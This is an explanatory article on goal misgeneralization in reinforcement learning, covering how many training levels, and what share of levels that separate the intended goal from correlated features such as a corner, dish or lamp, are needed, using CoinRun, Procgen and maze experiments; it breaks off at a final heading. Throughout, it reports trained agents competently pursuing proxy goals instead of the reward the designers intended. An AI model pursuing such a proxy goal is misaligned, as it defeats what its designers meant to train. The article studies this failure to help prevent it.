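# How much environment diversity is needed as the number of correlated features grows

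## Goals, proxies and what counts as a different environment

Environment diversity is the variety of situations in which a machine learning system trains. Developers vary these situations mostly to make the system more competent, because a system that has practised on one version of a task often fails on a slightly altered version. Variety also affects which goal the system learns. Training rewards one outcome, but other features may accompany that outcome in every training situation, and a system that learnt to seek one of them instead would receive the same reward. Adding situations in which the outcome and these features do not occur together can correct this. The number and kind of situations needed depend on how many accompanying features there are.

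Most work on the problem uses reinforcement learning, in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. During training, the agent tries out actions, and its policy shifts towards those that bring more reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the optimal policy as the one with the highest expected return, which is the sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counted for less. In Murphy's example, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so an optimal policy takes the shortest route to a single reward.

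A level is one concrete instance of an environment, such as a maze with its walls and objects in particular places. Agents usually train on many levels. Designing them by hand is slow, so researchers use procedural generation, in which an algorithm produces each level from a random seed. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual setup. A seed, an ID or a list of parameters determines the level, and researchers train on one set of levels and test on another. In the standard protocol for Procgen, OpenAI's suite of procedurally generated video games, an agent trains on 200 seeds and is tested on the full range of seeds. The generalization gap is performance on the training levels minus performance on unseen levels from the same generator.

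### The mouse in the maze

Suppose an agent steers a mouse through a maze on a square grid. The agent earns a reward of 1 when the mouse reaches a piece of cheese, which ends the episode. Reaching the cheese is the intended goal, meaning the goal the designer wanted the reward to teach. In every training level, the cheese is in the top-left corner, on a dish, under a lamp. Only the walls and the mouse's starting square change between levels.

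Most of this maze comes from published experiments. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a mouse on mazes with the cheese always in the upper right corner, then placed the cheese at random. The mouse still ran to the corner instead of the cheese. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the maze with the cheese in the top-left corner and made another version with the cheese on a dish. The lamp is invented to give the example a third feature.

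At least these goals fit the training levels equally well:

- reach the cheese;
- reach the top-left corner;
- reach the dish;
- reach the square under the lamp;
- reach the cheese if a dish or a lamp marks it, and otherwise go to the corner.

In each training level, the same shortest path is the best policy for any of these goals, and it earns the same reward. More training on these levels will make the mouse faster without favouring one goal over another.

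The corner, the dish and the lamp are correlated features, which are properties of the environment that accompany the intended goal in training without being part of it. A proxy goal is a different goal that earns nearly the same reward as the intended goal in training but a different reward in other environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat every goal as a reward function, so a proxy goal is another reward function on the same maze, such as one that rewards reaching the corner. The designer never uses the proxy reward function in training.

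A correlated feature can be a condition of the environment rather than an object in it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect apples in a grid world where monsters chase it and shields protect it. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so "collect shields" and "collect shields while there are monsters" led to nearly the same behavior. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields instead of concentrating on apples.

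Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit of a proxy goal in situations unlike those of training. Competence distinguishes it from ordinary failure. In another experiment described by Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they swapped the partner for one that took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and collected repeated penalties. The reward was correct throughout, but the agent went wrong because following the partner in training always meant visiting the spheres in the right order.

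Shah and colleagues count an agent as having a goal if its behaviour is consistent with performing some task well, whether or not it has desires or represents the goal internally. There is also evidence that such agents behave coherently outside training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, some of them on two different objects in turn. They then offered each agent pairs of objects, 276 pairs in all. The training reward did not specify which object to choose. They fitted a single score to each object for each agent, and these scores predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90 percent of held-out pairs.

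It is harder to predict which of the fitting goals an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a yellow line, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, following colour over shape. Brown and Young found the opposite tendency, with their agents relying more on shape than on colour. In most of their experiments with the dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately encoded its position six times in the agent's observations and the cheese's position only once, to encourage a policy based on the dish. A designer who relies on training to produce the intended goal is therefore depending on details that vary between set-ups. The alternative is to change the training levels so that pursuing a wrong goal earns less reward.

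### Distinguishing levels

Some levels can impose such a cost and some cannot. Abdel Sadek and colleagues draw the line by comparing optimal policies. Take an intended goal, a proxy goal and one level. The level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy in that level is also optimal for the intended goal. In symbols, with θ for the level, R for the intended goal and R̃ for the proxy:

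optimal policies for R̃ in θ ⊆ optimal policies for R in θ

If the inclusion fails, the level is distinguishing, meaning that at least one policy is optimal for the proxy but not for the intended goal. For example, if the cheese is in the middle of the maze and the corner is open, a mouse that runs to the corner and stays there satisfies the proxy but gets no cheese.

A level counts as distinguishing if training in it can penalize perfect pursuit of the proxy, whether or not a mouse that seeks cheese would also satisfy the proxy. The penalty may not occur in practice. For example, if the cheese blocks the only corridor to the corner, the mouse can't reach the corner because eating the cheese ends the episode. All policies are then equally good by the proxy's standard, including sitting still, which never gets the cheese, so the level counts as distinguishing. But a mouse that heads for the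 corner anyway will eat the cheese on its way and earn the full reward. This is why the paper's full name for such a level is "possibly proxy distinguishing".

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also quantify the loss. For a constant C, a level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible return by more than C. Earlier work had no such scale. Langosco and colleagues count a case as goal misgeneralization when the agent's reward is low and its behaviour looks more like goal-seeking than like a policy without a goal, but they do not formally define "low", as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out.

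The distinguishing share, written α, is the fraction of training levels that are distinguishing for a given proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set α in their experiments by mixing levels from two generators, one that always puts the cheese in the corner and one that puts it anywhere. This value is approximate because walls sometimes cut the mouse off from the cheese, and a level with unreachable cheese doesn't penalize any policy. The set-up also assumes that trainers can build distinguishing levels once they have identified them, and that the reward remains correct on those levels. Most importantly for counting environments, α depends on both the training set and the proxy, so the same set of mazes can have a high share for the corner proxy and a share of zero for the lamp proxy.

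### Three meanings of diversity

Researchers who call a training set diverse may be referring to the number of levels, the distinguishing share for a given proxy, or the number of features that vary independently. One of these quantities can change with little change in the others.

The number of levels can grow without limit while the distinguishing share, α, stays at zero. The maze of Abdel Sadek and colleagues is a grid of 13 by 13 squares. With the cheese in the corner and the mouse on a given starting square, each of the other 167 squares may or may not hold a wall, which allows 2^167 layouts, about 2 × 10^50. If the mouse can reach the corner, the shortest path to it is also the shortest path to the cheese, so every policy that is optimal for the corner is optimal for the cheese. If the mouse can't reach the corner, no policy earns any reward under either goal, so all policies are optimal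 for both. Every layout is therefore non-distinguishing, and α would be exactly zero even if training used them all. The same argument applies to the dish and the lamp, which always stay with the cheese.

Training on a million layouts forces the mouse to learn to find its way through mazes in general, whereas with a handful it could memorize a few routes. Langosco and colleagues list this kind of diversity among the preconditions of goal misgeneralization, because an agent without robust capabilities could not competently pursue the wrong goal. The generalization gap, the usual measurement, can be zero even if the mouse has learned to seek the corner instead of the cheese, because unseen mazes from the same generator also have their cheese in the corner. After watching agents run past a coin that had always been at the far end of their training levels, Langosco and colleagues concluded that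 "diversity of a different sort is needed".

Moving the objects supplies it, but how they move matters a lot. The table compares four ways of generating a million mazes. The shares come from counting, ignoring mazes with unreachable objects and the rare ones where two objects land on the same square by chance. The last column is for the conditional proxy from the list above, "reach the cheese if a dish or a lamp marks it, and otherwise go to the corner".

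| What changes between levels | α for the corner | α for the dish | α for the lamp | α for the conditional proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walls and starting square only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Also the cheese, with dish and lamp always beside it | about 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Also the dish in half of the levels, and the lamp in the other half | about 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Also the dish and the lamp, each with probability 1/2, independently | about 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | about 1/4 |

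When the cheese, the dish and the lamp are always placed together, nearly every level separates the cheese from the corner, but none separates it from the dish. A designer who had thought only of the corner would see a distinguishing share close to 1 and might stop there. The two bottom rows have identical shares for all three simple proxies, but differ in whether the dish and the lamp are ever both away from the cheese in the same level. If they never are, a mouse could learn to seek the cheese only when the dish or the lamp is with it, and no training level would reveal this. Independent variation produces the missing combination in about a quarter of the levels. The number of independently varied features is therefore worth counting separately, because a high share for each feature alone does not guarantee that any level will distinguish the goal from proxies that combine features, and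 the number of such combinations grows with every feature.

Some generators don't let a designer vary features in this way. Procgen builds each level from its seed alone, so *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) describes its generation process as uncontrollable and unobservable. A researcher can generate ten thousand more levels but can't request one with the lamp moved and the dish left in place. Minigrid, a family of simple grid worlds, instead accepts parameters for each object's location, starting state and appearance. Kirk and colleagues argue that purely procedural generation limits how precise an experiment can be, and they recommend combining it with factors that the researcher controls.

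Three features are few enough to vary by hand. Suppose a fourth were added, a hum that always comes from the square with the cheese. It would add a column of zeros to the table until some levels moved the hum elsewhere, and it would create new conditional proxies that combine the hum with the corner, the dish and the lamp. As such features accumulate, which of these has to grow to keep the intended goal apart from its proxies, and how fast: the number of levels, the distinguishing share or the number of features varied independently?

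## Test performance against the number of training levels

The number of levels is the easiest of the three quantities to vary. Researchers fix a generator, draw training sets of different sizes from it and train an agent on each set for the same number of steps. They test every agent on levels from the whole generator. Plotting scores against training set size gives one curve for training levels and one for new levels. The distance between the curves is the generalization gap, and the training set size at which they meet is a rough measure of how many levels the game requires.

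### The CoinRun curves

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured test performance against the number of training levels in CoinRun, a platform game they built for the purpose. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles that kill on contact to reach a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. The generator picks one of three difficulty settings at random for each level.

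Eight agents trained on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and a ninth trained on an unbounded supply and encountered about 2 million different levels. Every agent trained for 256 million steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that collects episodes with the current policy, then changes the policy by a limited amount to favour the actions that turned out better than expected. The experiment was repeated five times with fresh training sets and run with two neural networks: Nature-CNN, a small image-processing network with three convolutional layers, and IMPALA-CNN, a deeper one. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

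| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, new levels | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unbounded | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

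With 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all the training levels and about two thirds of the new ones. The gap between training and test performance fell below one percentage point at 8,000 levels for IMPALA-CNN, but was still 1.7 points at 16,000 for Nature-CNN on the same game. The number of levels needed therefore depends on the learner as well as on the generator. With the training set held at 500 levels, Cobbe and colleagues also raised test performance by penalizing large network weights, by randomly switching off parts of the network and by covering parts of the image with coloured rectangles. Making the agent act more randomly in training helped more than any of these.

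### Procgen and the 500-level test

CoinRun became the first of the 16 games in Procgen. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels in every game. They trained each agent with PPO for 200 million steps and ran each condition four times. In almost all the games, agents strongly overfitted to small training sets, doing much better on the training levels than on others. They needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

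Few laboratories have the computing power to repeat this. One training run of 200 million steps took about 24 hours on a graphics processor, so testing a single training-set size in 16 games, with four runs each, would take about 1,500 processor-hours. Cobbe and colleagues therefore recommended a fixed test with 500 training levels. They chose 500 because it lay near the region of the curves where generalization begins to take effect. *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, OpenAI's summary of the CoinRun work, calls the same number ideal for a benchmark because the baseline agents struggled with so few levels. For the easy versions of the games, Cobbe and colleagues recommended 200 levels and 25 million steps, which takes about three processor-hours per run. Both level counts were meant to leave room for better methods to show improvement, so neither is an estimate of how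 many levels are enough.

The Procgen team also trained agents on the easy games with the levels in a fixed sequence. Agents moved to the next level only when they completed the current one, and a failure ended the episode. This resembles training on the older Atari games, in which the agent meets nearly identical situations every time. In most games, agents became competent at the first several levels and rarely got beyond the twentieth. When the team then put the levels in random order, the same agents performed so badly that they seemed to have learned almost nothing general about the game, so good progress through a sequence of levels is weak evidence of a general skill.

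Widening IMPALA-CNN by factors of two and four multiplies its number of parameters by about four and sixteen. The wider networks learned faster on the full range of levels. They also scored higher on new levels after training on 500, even though larger networks might be expected to memorize more and generalize less. Nature-CNN almost completely failed to train.

### Why training scores can rise with more levels

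In supervised learning, training performance commonly falls as the training set grows, because a larger set is usually harder to fit. In many Procgen games, the training score also fell at first as the number of training levels grew, but then rose again.

The effect is easiest to see in CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant from the 2018 experiments in which the agent has to explore to collect all the coins scattered across platforms. With 100 training levels, Cobbe and colleagues' agents scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. With 1,600 levels, the training score fell to 10.4 while the test score rose to 8.9. With 409,600 levels, both scores were about 15.2, so even the training score was higher than with 100 levels.

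Both papers attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. A generator produces an unsorted mix of easy and hard levels, and a large set contains many easy ones. If the agent learns a skill on the easy levels that also works on harder ones, its score improves across the whole training set. With a small set, the agent has fewer easy levels to start from and less incentive to learn such a skill.

Results from training on a single level support this explanation. For eight of the Procgen games, the team trained PPO on just one difficult level. A randomly acting agent almost never reaches a reward in these levels, and after 200 million steps the mean return was zero in all eight games. Varied training levels had made these games learnable by including some where an untrained agent sometimes succeeds by accident.

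### Does a more varied generator need more levels?

These curves would show directly how much diversity is needed as features accumulate if the required number of levels rose with the number of features a generator varies. A comparison in *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (Andres, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) seems to support this. In four tasks from Minigrid, a family of simple grid worlds, agents trained on 1,000 levels performed about as well on new levels as on familiar ones. For the Procgen games Ninja and Climber, whose curves Andres and colleagues reproduced from the 2020 paper, closing the gap between familiar and new levels took more than 10,000 training levels. They attribute the difference to the greater variability of the Procgen games.

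This may be right, but the two sets of curves come from experiments that differ in many other ways. The Minigrid agents saw a small patch of squares described by symbols, while the Procgen agents saw pictures and had to learn to recognize the objects in them. The Minigrid agents also trained with a different algorithm, which combined imitation with a bonus for exploring. The 2018 experiments also include RandomMazes, in which the agent must find its way through mazes of 3 to 25 squares a side while seeing only the squares around it.

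| Game | What varies between levels | What the agent observes | Training steps | Levels at which the gap nearly closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minigrid, four tasks | Layout, starting position, objects and colours | Symbols for 7 × 7 squares | 10–20 million | About 1,000 |
| CoinRun with IMPALA-CNN | Platform sections, crates and obstacles | Picture of the surroundings | 256 million | About 8,000 |
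| Ninja and Climber | Platforms, hazards and images | Picture of the surroundings | 200 million | More than 10,000 |
| RandomMazes | Size and layout of the maze | Picture of 9 × 9 squares | 256 million | About 64,000 |

RandomMazes fits the explanation badly. Agents needed about eight times as many levels as in CoinRun, even though RandomMazes has fewer varied features by a simple count. Its levels contain walls, empty squares and a goal, with no enemies. With 8,000 mazes, the agents solved 98.5 percent of the training mazes and 83.3 percent of new ones. They probably needed more levels because an agent that sees only part of a maze must remember where it has been. Cobbe and colleagues therefore gave it a network with memory, and they suggest that the need to memorize and recall makes generalization harder.

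The comparison across games is uncontrolled, so it can't show how the required number of training levels grows with the number of features. A controlled experiment would keep the task, algorithm, observations and training time the same while the generator varies one feature, then two, then three.

The curves do support the weaker conclusion that the number of levels required is tiny compared with the number possible. CoinRun accepts 2^32 seeds, about 4.3 billion, so 8,000 levels are fewer than two in every million. Networks that learn to avoid a saw in some levels evidently also avoid it when the platforms are arranged differently, so they don't need to practise every combination of features. This is encouraging for competence, but it doesn't carry over to proxies, because an agent needs a reason to abandon a proxy and a sample of levels may contain none.

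### Newer methods at fixed level counts

The CoinRun and Procgen curves date from 2018 and 2020, and most later work compares methods at a fixed number of levels, which doesn't show whether newer methods need fewer. *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Mandi, Abbeel and James, 2022) is an exception. It trained agents on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 CoinRun levels and tested them on 20 new ones. Agents trained on more levels did better on the new ones, both immediately and after further practice on each. This confirms the direction of the older curves, but 20 test levels are too few to locate the point where the gap between training and test performance closes.

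Papers from 2026 still use the 200-level version of Procgen. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on the first 200 levels of each game and tests on the levels after them. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) uses a learned model of the game to generate practice episodes, and reports higher scores on new Procgen levels than other methods that learn from recorded data. A higher score at one training-set size suggests that a method would reach a given score with fewer levels, but estimating how many fewer requires scores at several training-set sizes. It is not known whether the best current methods would close the gap at 1,000 levels or still need 10,000.

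The gap between training and test scores can also be misread when the number of training levels is fixed. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained agents on 200 levels in eight Procgen games and compared them with a program that picks actions at random. In Heist, a game of locks and keys, the trained agents scored 2.9 on new levels and the random program 3.2, a difference within the noise. A small gap in such a case would mean only that the agent had learned little. When Keshari trained the Heist agents on the same 200 levels for 25 million steps instead of 8 million, their score on those levels rose to 6.9, well above chance, but their score on new levels did not change.

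Test scores also depend on how the agent chooses its actions. A trained policy assigns a probability to each action, and the tester can either sample actions from these probabilities or always take the most probable one. In the game Miner, Keshari found that the same trained networks scored 5.9 on new levels with sampling and 0.6 with the most probable action, while random play scored 1.2. Keshari used much less computation than the Procgen team, and policies trained for longer may be less sensitive to this choice. Still, it is hard to compare the size of the gap between two papers unless both state how actions were chosen in the test.

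Some methods shrink the gap without any new levels from the designer. Prioritized level replay trains the agent more often on levels where it predicts future reward poorly. In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) confirmed that this shrinks the gap in Procgen with the training set held at 200 levels. Their own method also learns a model of the starting levels and generates more levels that resemble them. On unseen levels of a grid-world navigation task, its agents earned 1.2 times the return of the next best method. The designer can supply fewer levels this way, but the agent still trains on a larger number, and any correlation in the starting set is likely to reappear in the generated levels.

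### The square-root bound

In the standard statistical account, the gap between training and test performance shrinks because sampling error falls as the number of levels grows. Suppose a fixed policy solves 80 percent of all the levels a generator can produce. On a random sample of n levels, the share it solves will typically differ from 80 percent by about √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), which is 4 percentage points for 100 levels and 0.4 points for 10,000. Quadrupling the number of levels halves the error.

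Training complicates this because the policy is no longer independent of the sample. An agent can adapt to the particular levels it practises on, which raises its score there and nowhere else. A theorem that Garcin and colleagues take from earlier work adds a term for this:

gap ≤ √( 2D² × I(L; π) / |L| )

Here |L| is the number of training levels, and D is a constant large enough that expected returns always lie between −D/2 and D/2. I(L; π) is the mutual information between the training levels and the policy, which measures how much the agent's actions reveal about which training level it is in. It is high for an agent that recognizes each maze from the first image and follows a memorized route, and low for one that chooses its moves from the walls it sees along the way. If I(L; π) stays constant as levels are added, the bound falls in proportion to 1/√|L|.

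Garcin and colleagues trained agents on 200 Procgen levels, then used a linear classifier to identify the current level from the agent's internal representation. The classifier was right 49 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for guessing. Prioritized replay reduced its accuracy to 35 percent. Across games and training methods, the amount of information about the level in the representation had a correlation of 0.6 with the gap between training and test performance. These results suggest that memorizing individual levels accounts for a good part of the gap.

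The measured curves also depart from a square-root shape, in which going from 1,000 to 16,000 levels would divide the gap by four. In CoinRun with Nature-CNN, the gap fell from 23.2 points to 1.7, a factor of 14. In RandomMazes it only halved, from 24.0 to 11.7, and then dropped to 0.9 by 64,000 levels. The formula is an upper bound, so the gap can fall faster or more slowly than the formula as long as it stays below the bound. The sudden drops probably occur because memorizing stops helping once there are too many levels, and the information term then falls as well. The formula is a poor guide to how many levels a particular game will need.

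A small gap also does not guarantee a good agent, since an agent that learned nothing would have a gap of zero. One of the training methods that Garcin and colleagues tested was designed to favour levels that the agent could not tell apart. It cut the classifier's accuracy to 19 percent and produced the smallest gaps, but also the worst scores on new levels.

The theorem assumes that the training and test levels come from the same distribution. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) distinguishes this within-distribution generalization from out-of-distribution generalization, where the process that produces the test cases has changed. Guarantees for out-of-distribution generalization need explicit assumptions about what has changed. For example, *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a bound for test environments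 with added visual distractions that depends on how similarly the agent represents the training and test environments. Adding levels from the original generator does not necessarily make those representations more similar.

Agents can fail this second kind of test completely. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) trained agents on an endless supply of generated levels in four arcade games and then tested them on human-designed levels. In Frogs, a version of Frogger, their best agents won 57 percent of new generated levels at the highest difficulty but none of the five human-designed ones. In Solarfox, another of the games, agents scored similarly on both kinds of level. The Frogs agents had overfitted to the generator itself, and comparing their performance on two sets of levels from that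 generator cannot detect this.

### How a proxy survives a closed gap

A correlated feature can cause the same failure without lowering the test score. In the mazes where the cheese is always in the top-left corner, a perfect corner-seeking policy and a perfect cheese-seeking policy earn the same return in every level, whether or not it was in the training set. The two policies therefore have the same gap between training and test return for any training set, and that gap approaches zero as the set grows.

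In CoinRun, the coin is at the far right of every level, including the levels Cobbe and colleagues used for testing. Their best agents solved 98.3 percent of new levels after training on an unlimited supply of levels, but an agent that had only learned to reach the right-hand end could have scored the same. Langosco and colleagues later showed that agents trained this way run past a coin placed elsewhere. The original curves measured competence accurately, but they don't show whether the agents had learned to get the coin or to reach the right-hand end.

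The gap would be nearly as uninformative if the generator occasionally broke the correlation. Suppose it put the coin somewhere other than the right-hand end in one level out of a thousand, and running to the end earned nothing in those levels. An agent that always ran to the end would lose 0.1 percentage points on both training and new levels, so the gap would not change. The drop in the test score would be hard to notice, since the scores of the best CoinRun agents varied by 0.16 points between repetitions of the same experiment. But an agent trained on 2 million levels would encounter about 2,000 in which its proxy earned nothing.

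## How often the goal and a proxy must come apart in training

Whether 2,000 such levels would teach an agent to go for the coin depends on what share of its training they make up, which could be a tenth or a thousandth, and on whether the coin appears all over the level or only a few steps from its usual place. These effects are easiest to study with a single known proxy, because the researcher can then build levels that penalize it and choose how many to include.

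### The displaced coin

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin next to the wall at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random reachable places, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

An agent that runs to the end of the level will sometimes hit a displaced coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. Their trained agents missed it less often, so the coin had some influence on them. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that the coin had almost no influence. Their agents earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible.

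"Run to the right" and "run to the wall" are different goals that both fit the training levels. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. Agents that reached it ran straight through in all 114 cases, which fits the first goal. But the critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward and guides the policy's training, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, with or without a coin there. One training run had therefore produced two proxies, and moving the coin in the training levels penalizes both.

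Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, placing the coin at random in a larger share of the levels each time. Changing only 2 percent of levels made the agents much less likely to run past a displaced coin, and changing more reduced this further. The researchers counted agents that died or got stuck separately, so that they would not mistake a lack of skill for a wrong goal.

Langosco and colleagues tested no share between zero and 2 percent, so their experiment doesn't establish that an agent needs 2 percent. The agents might have improved nearly as much with 1 percent or less. Larger shares brought further gains, so 2 percent did not remove the problem completely.

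### Monsters that run out

A designer can also expose a proxy without moving anything, by letting episodes run longer. In the grid world of Shah and colleagues, for example, agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters had gone. Each episode starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters on a 14-by-14 grid. An agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when a monster catches it without a shield. If the agent has a shield, the monster and the shield both disappear.

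Shah and colleagues also trained some agents on 100-step episodes and others on 200-step episodes, then tested all of them on 200-step episodes. The two groups behaved almost identically. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random, which suggests they had stopped looking for shields.

All three conditions used the same kind of starting grid, but the longer episodes included more of the time after the last monster had disappeared. If the last monster disappears at step 40, for example, 60 percent of a 100-step episode is free of monsters, while a 25-step episode ends before the monsters are gone.

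The short episodes contained some evidence against the proxy, since the agents earned points for the apples they ate but none for picking up shields. But an agent that always preferred shields still did well in a 25-step episode, so training put little pressure on it to change. More training would probably not have helped. Shah and colleagues trained each agent for at least 3 billion steps, or 120 million short episodes, and by then performance had stopped changing.

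The result was also a matter of degree. After the monsters were gone, the agents trained on short episodes shifted somewhat from shields to apples, but less than the other agents did. A single label such as "has the wrong goal" leaves out this partial shift, just as it leaves out that the CoinRun agents ran past most displaced coins but not all.

### Why near-optimal training can keep a proxy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem about proxies that a policy can pursue in training with little loss of return. They assume that returns lie between 0 and 1, that a fraction α of the training levels is distinguishing, and that training may end at any policy whose average return is within a small amount ε of the best possible. The proof has four steps.

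1. Let A be the best possible average return on the distinguishing levels and B the best possible on all the others. A perfect policy earns αA + (1 − α)B in training.
2. Now take a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in every level. On the non-distinguishing levels it also earns B, because every policy that is optimal for the proxy there is optimal for the intended goal by definition.
3. On the distinguishing levels it earns at least 0. Its average return in training is therefore at least (1 − α)B, which is at most αA below that of the perfect policy. Since A is at most 1, the shortfall is at most α.
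4. If α is no greater than ε, training may therefore end at this policy.

The same policy can do very badly after training. Suppose a fraction β of the levels it then encounters are distinguishing, and it falls short by more than C on each of them. Its average loss is then more than βC. If α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, distinguishing levels are rare in training but make up almost all of the levels afterwards.

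The mouse and the cheese show how little a proxy can cost. In the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a reward shrinks by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a mouse that reaches the cheese on step d earns 0.999^(d−1). Suppose that the shortest path takes 20 steps in every maze, which makes the best possible return 0.981, and that the cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of the mazes. Compare two mice:

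- One always runs to the corner by the shortest path. It earns 0.981 in 99 percent of the mazes and nothing in the rest, an average of 0.971.
- The other always goes for the cheese but wastes ten steps on the way. It earns 0.999^29 in every maze, which is also 0.971.

If ε is 0.01, training may end with either mouse. If the cheese is then away from the corner in every maze, the first mouse earns nothing and the second still earns about 0.971. The average training return doesn't distinguish the two, although the first has the wrong goal and the second has only a slight problem with navigation.

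With twice as many distinguishing levels, the mouse that runs to the corner would lose 0.0196 in training and fall outside the tolerance. In general, if a share α of the levels are distinguishing, a policy that is perfect on the others loses α times its average loss on the distinguishing levels. It falls outside the tolerance ε once α is greater than ε divided by that average loss. A proxy that loses only a tenth of the return on distinguishing levels can therefore stay within the tolerance when the share of those levels is about ten times as large as it could be for a proxy that loses all of the return.

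If training always found the exact optimum, ε would be 0 and it would be enough for any positive share of levels to penalize the proxy. On this account, even very rare distinguishing levels contain the information the agent needs, but they have to be common because real training stops short of the optimum.

The theorem shows that training can end in a proxy-seeking policy, but it can also end in one that seeks the cheese. Which kind the agent learns depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and training algorithm to settle on some solutions rather than others, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not model. It also depends on chance. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* followed up the finding that agents trained on a yellow line prefer a yellow gem to a red line. The paper reports that more than 1,000 agents trained in a simplified maze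 had learned to detect the goal object through one particular colour channel of the image. The choice of channel was arbitrary, and retraining with the same procedure but a different random seed could change which object an agent preferred.

### Thresholds under domain randomization

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents with domain randomization, which draws training levels at random from a fixed distribution. They varied the share of distinguishing training levels from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison, and tested every agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

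The experiments used three games. Two are the mazes with the cheese in the corner and the cheese on a dish. In the third, Keys and Chests, a mouse collects keys and uses them up opening chests, and only the chests earn a reward. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so a mouse that collects every key it can find does well. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wastes time.

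In each game, performance on the distinguishing levels dropped when their share in training fell below a threshold, which was about 10 percent for Cheese in the Corner and for Keys and Chests, and about 1 percent for Cheese on a Dish. Below these thresholds, the agents still did well in ordinary levels. In distinguishing levels they scored highly on the proxy goal, running to the corner or the dish or carrying more keys than they could use.

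The percentages don't show the large differences in the number of levels. Each round of training used 256 parallel copies of the game for 128 steps each, with freshly generated levels. If each copy received one new level per round, 200 million steps would cover about 1.6 million levels. The table gives the resulting estimates, with the CoinRun experiment for comparison.

| Game | Proxy | Levels in training | Share that was enough | Distinguishing levels at that share |
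|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the corner | About 1.6 million | About 10% | About 156,000 |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | About 3.1 million | About 10% | About 312,000 |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish | About 1.6 million | About 1% | About 16,000 |
| CoinRun | Run to the right-hand end | 100,000, used repeatedly | 2% gave a large improvement | 2,000 |

The true numbers for the cheese games are slightly lower. In Cheese in the Corner, about 7 percent of the levels that place the cheese freely put it where the mouse can't reach it.

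A threshold of 10 percent is surprisingly high. When 5 percent of levels are distinguishing, a mouse that always runs to the corner misses up to 5 percent of the available reward. That is a large loss for a mouse that otherwise solves its mazes well, so one would expect training to correct it. The theorem assumes that training could end at any policy within ε of the best, but these agents became good at the common levels and stayed bad at the rare ones. A designer therefore can't use an agent's measured shortfall in ordinary levels as ε to calculate the share of distinguishing levels that training needs.

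### Why the thresholds differ from 2 percent

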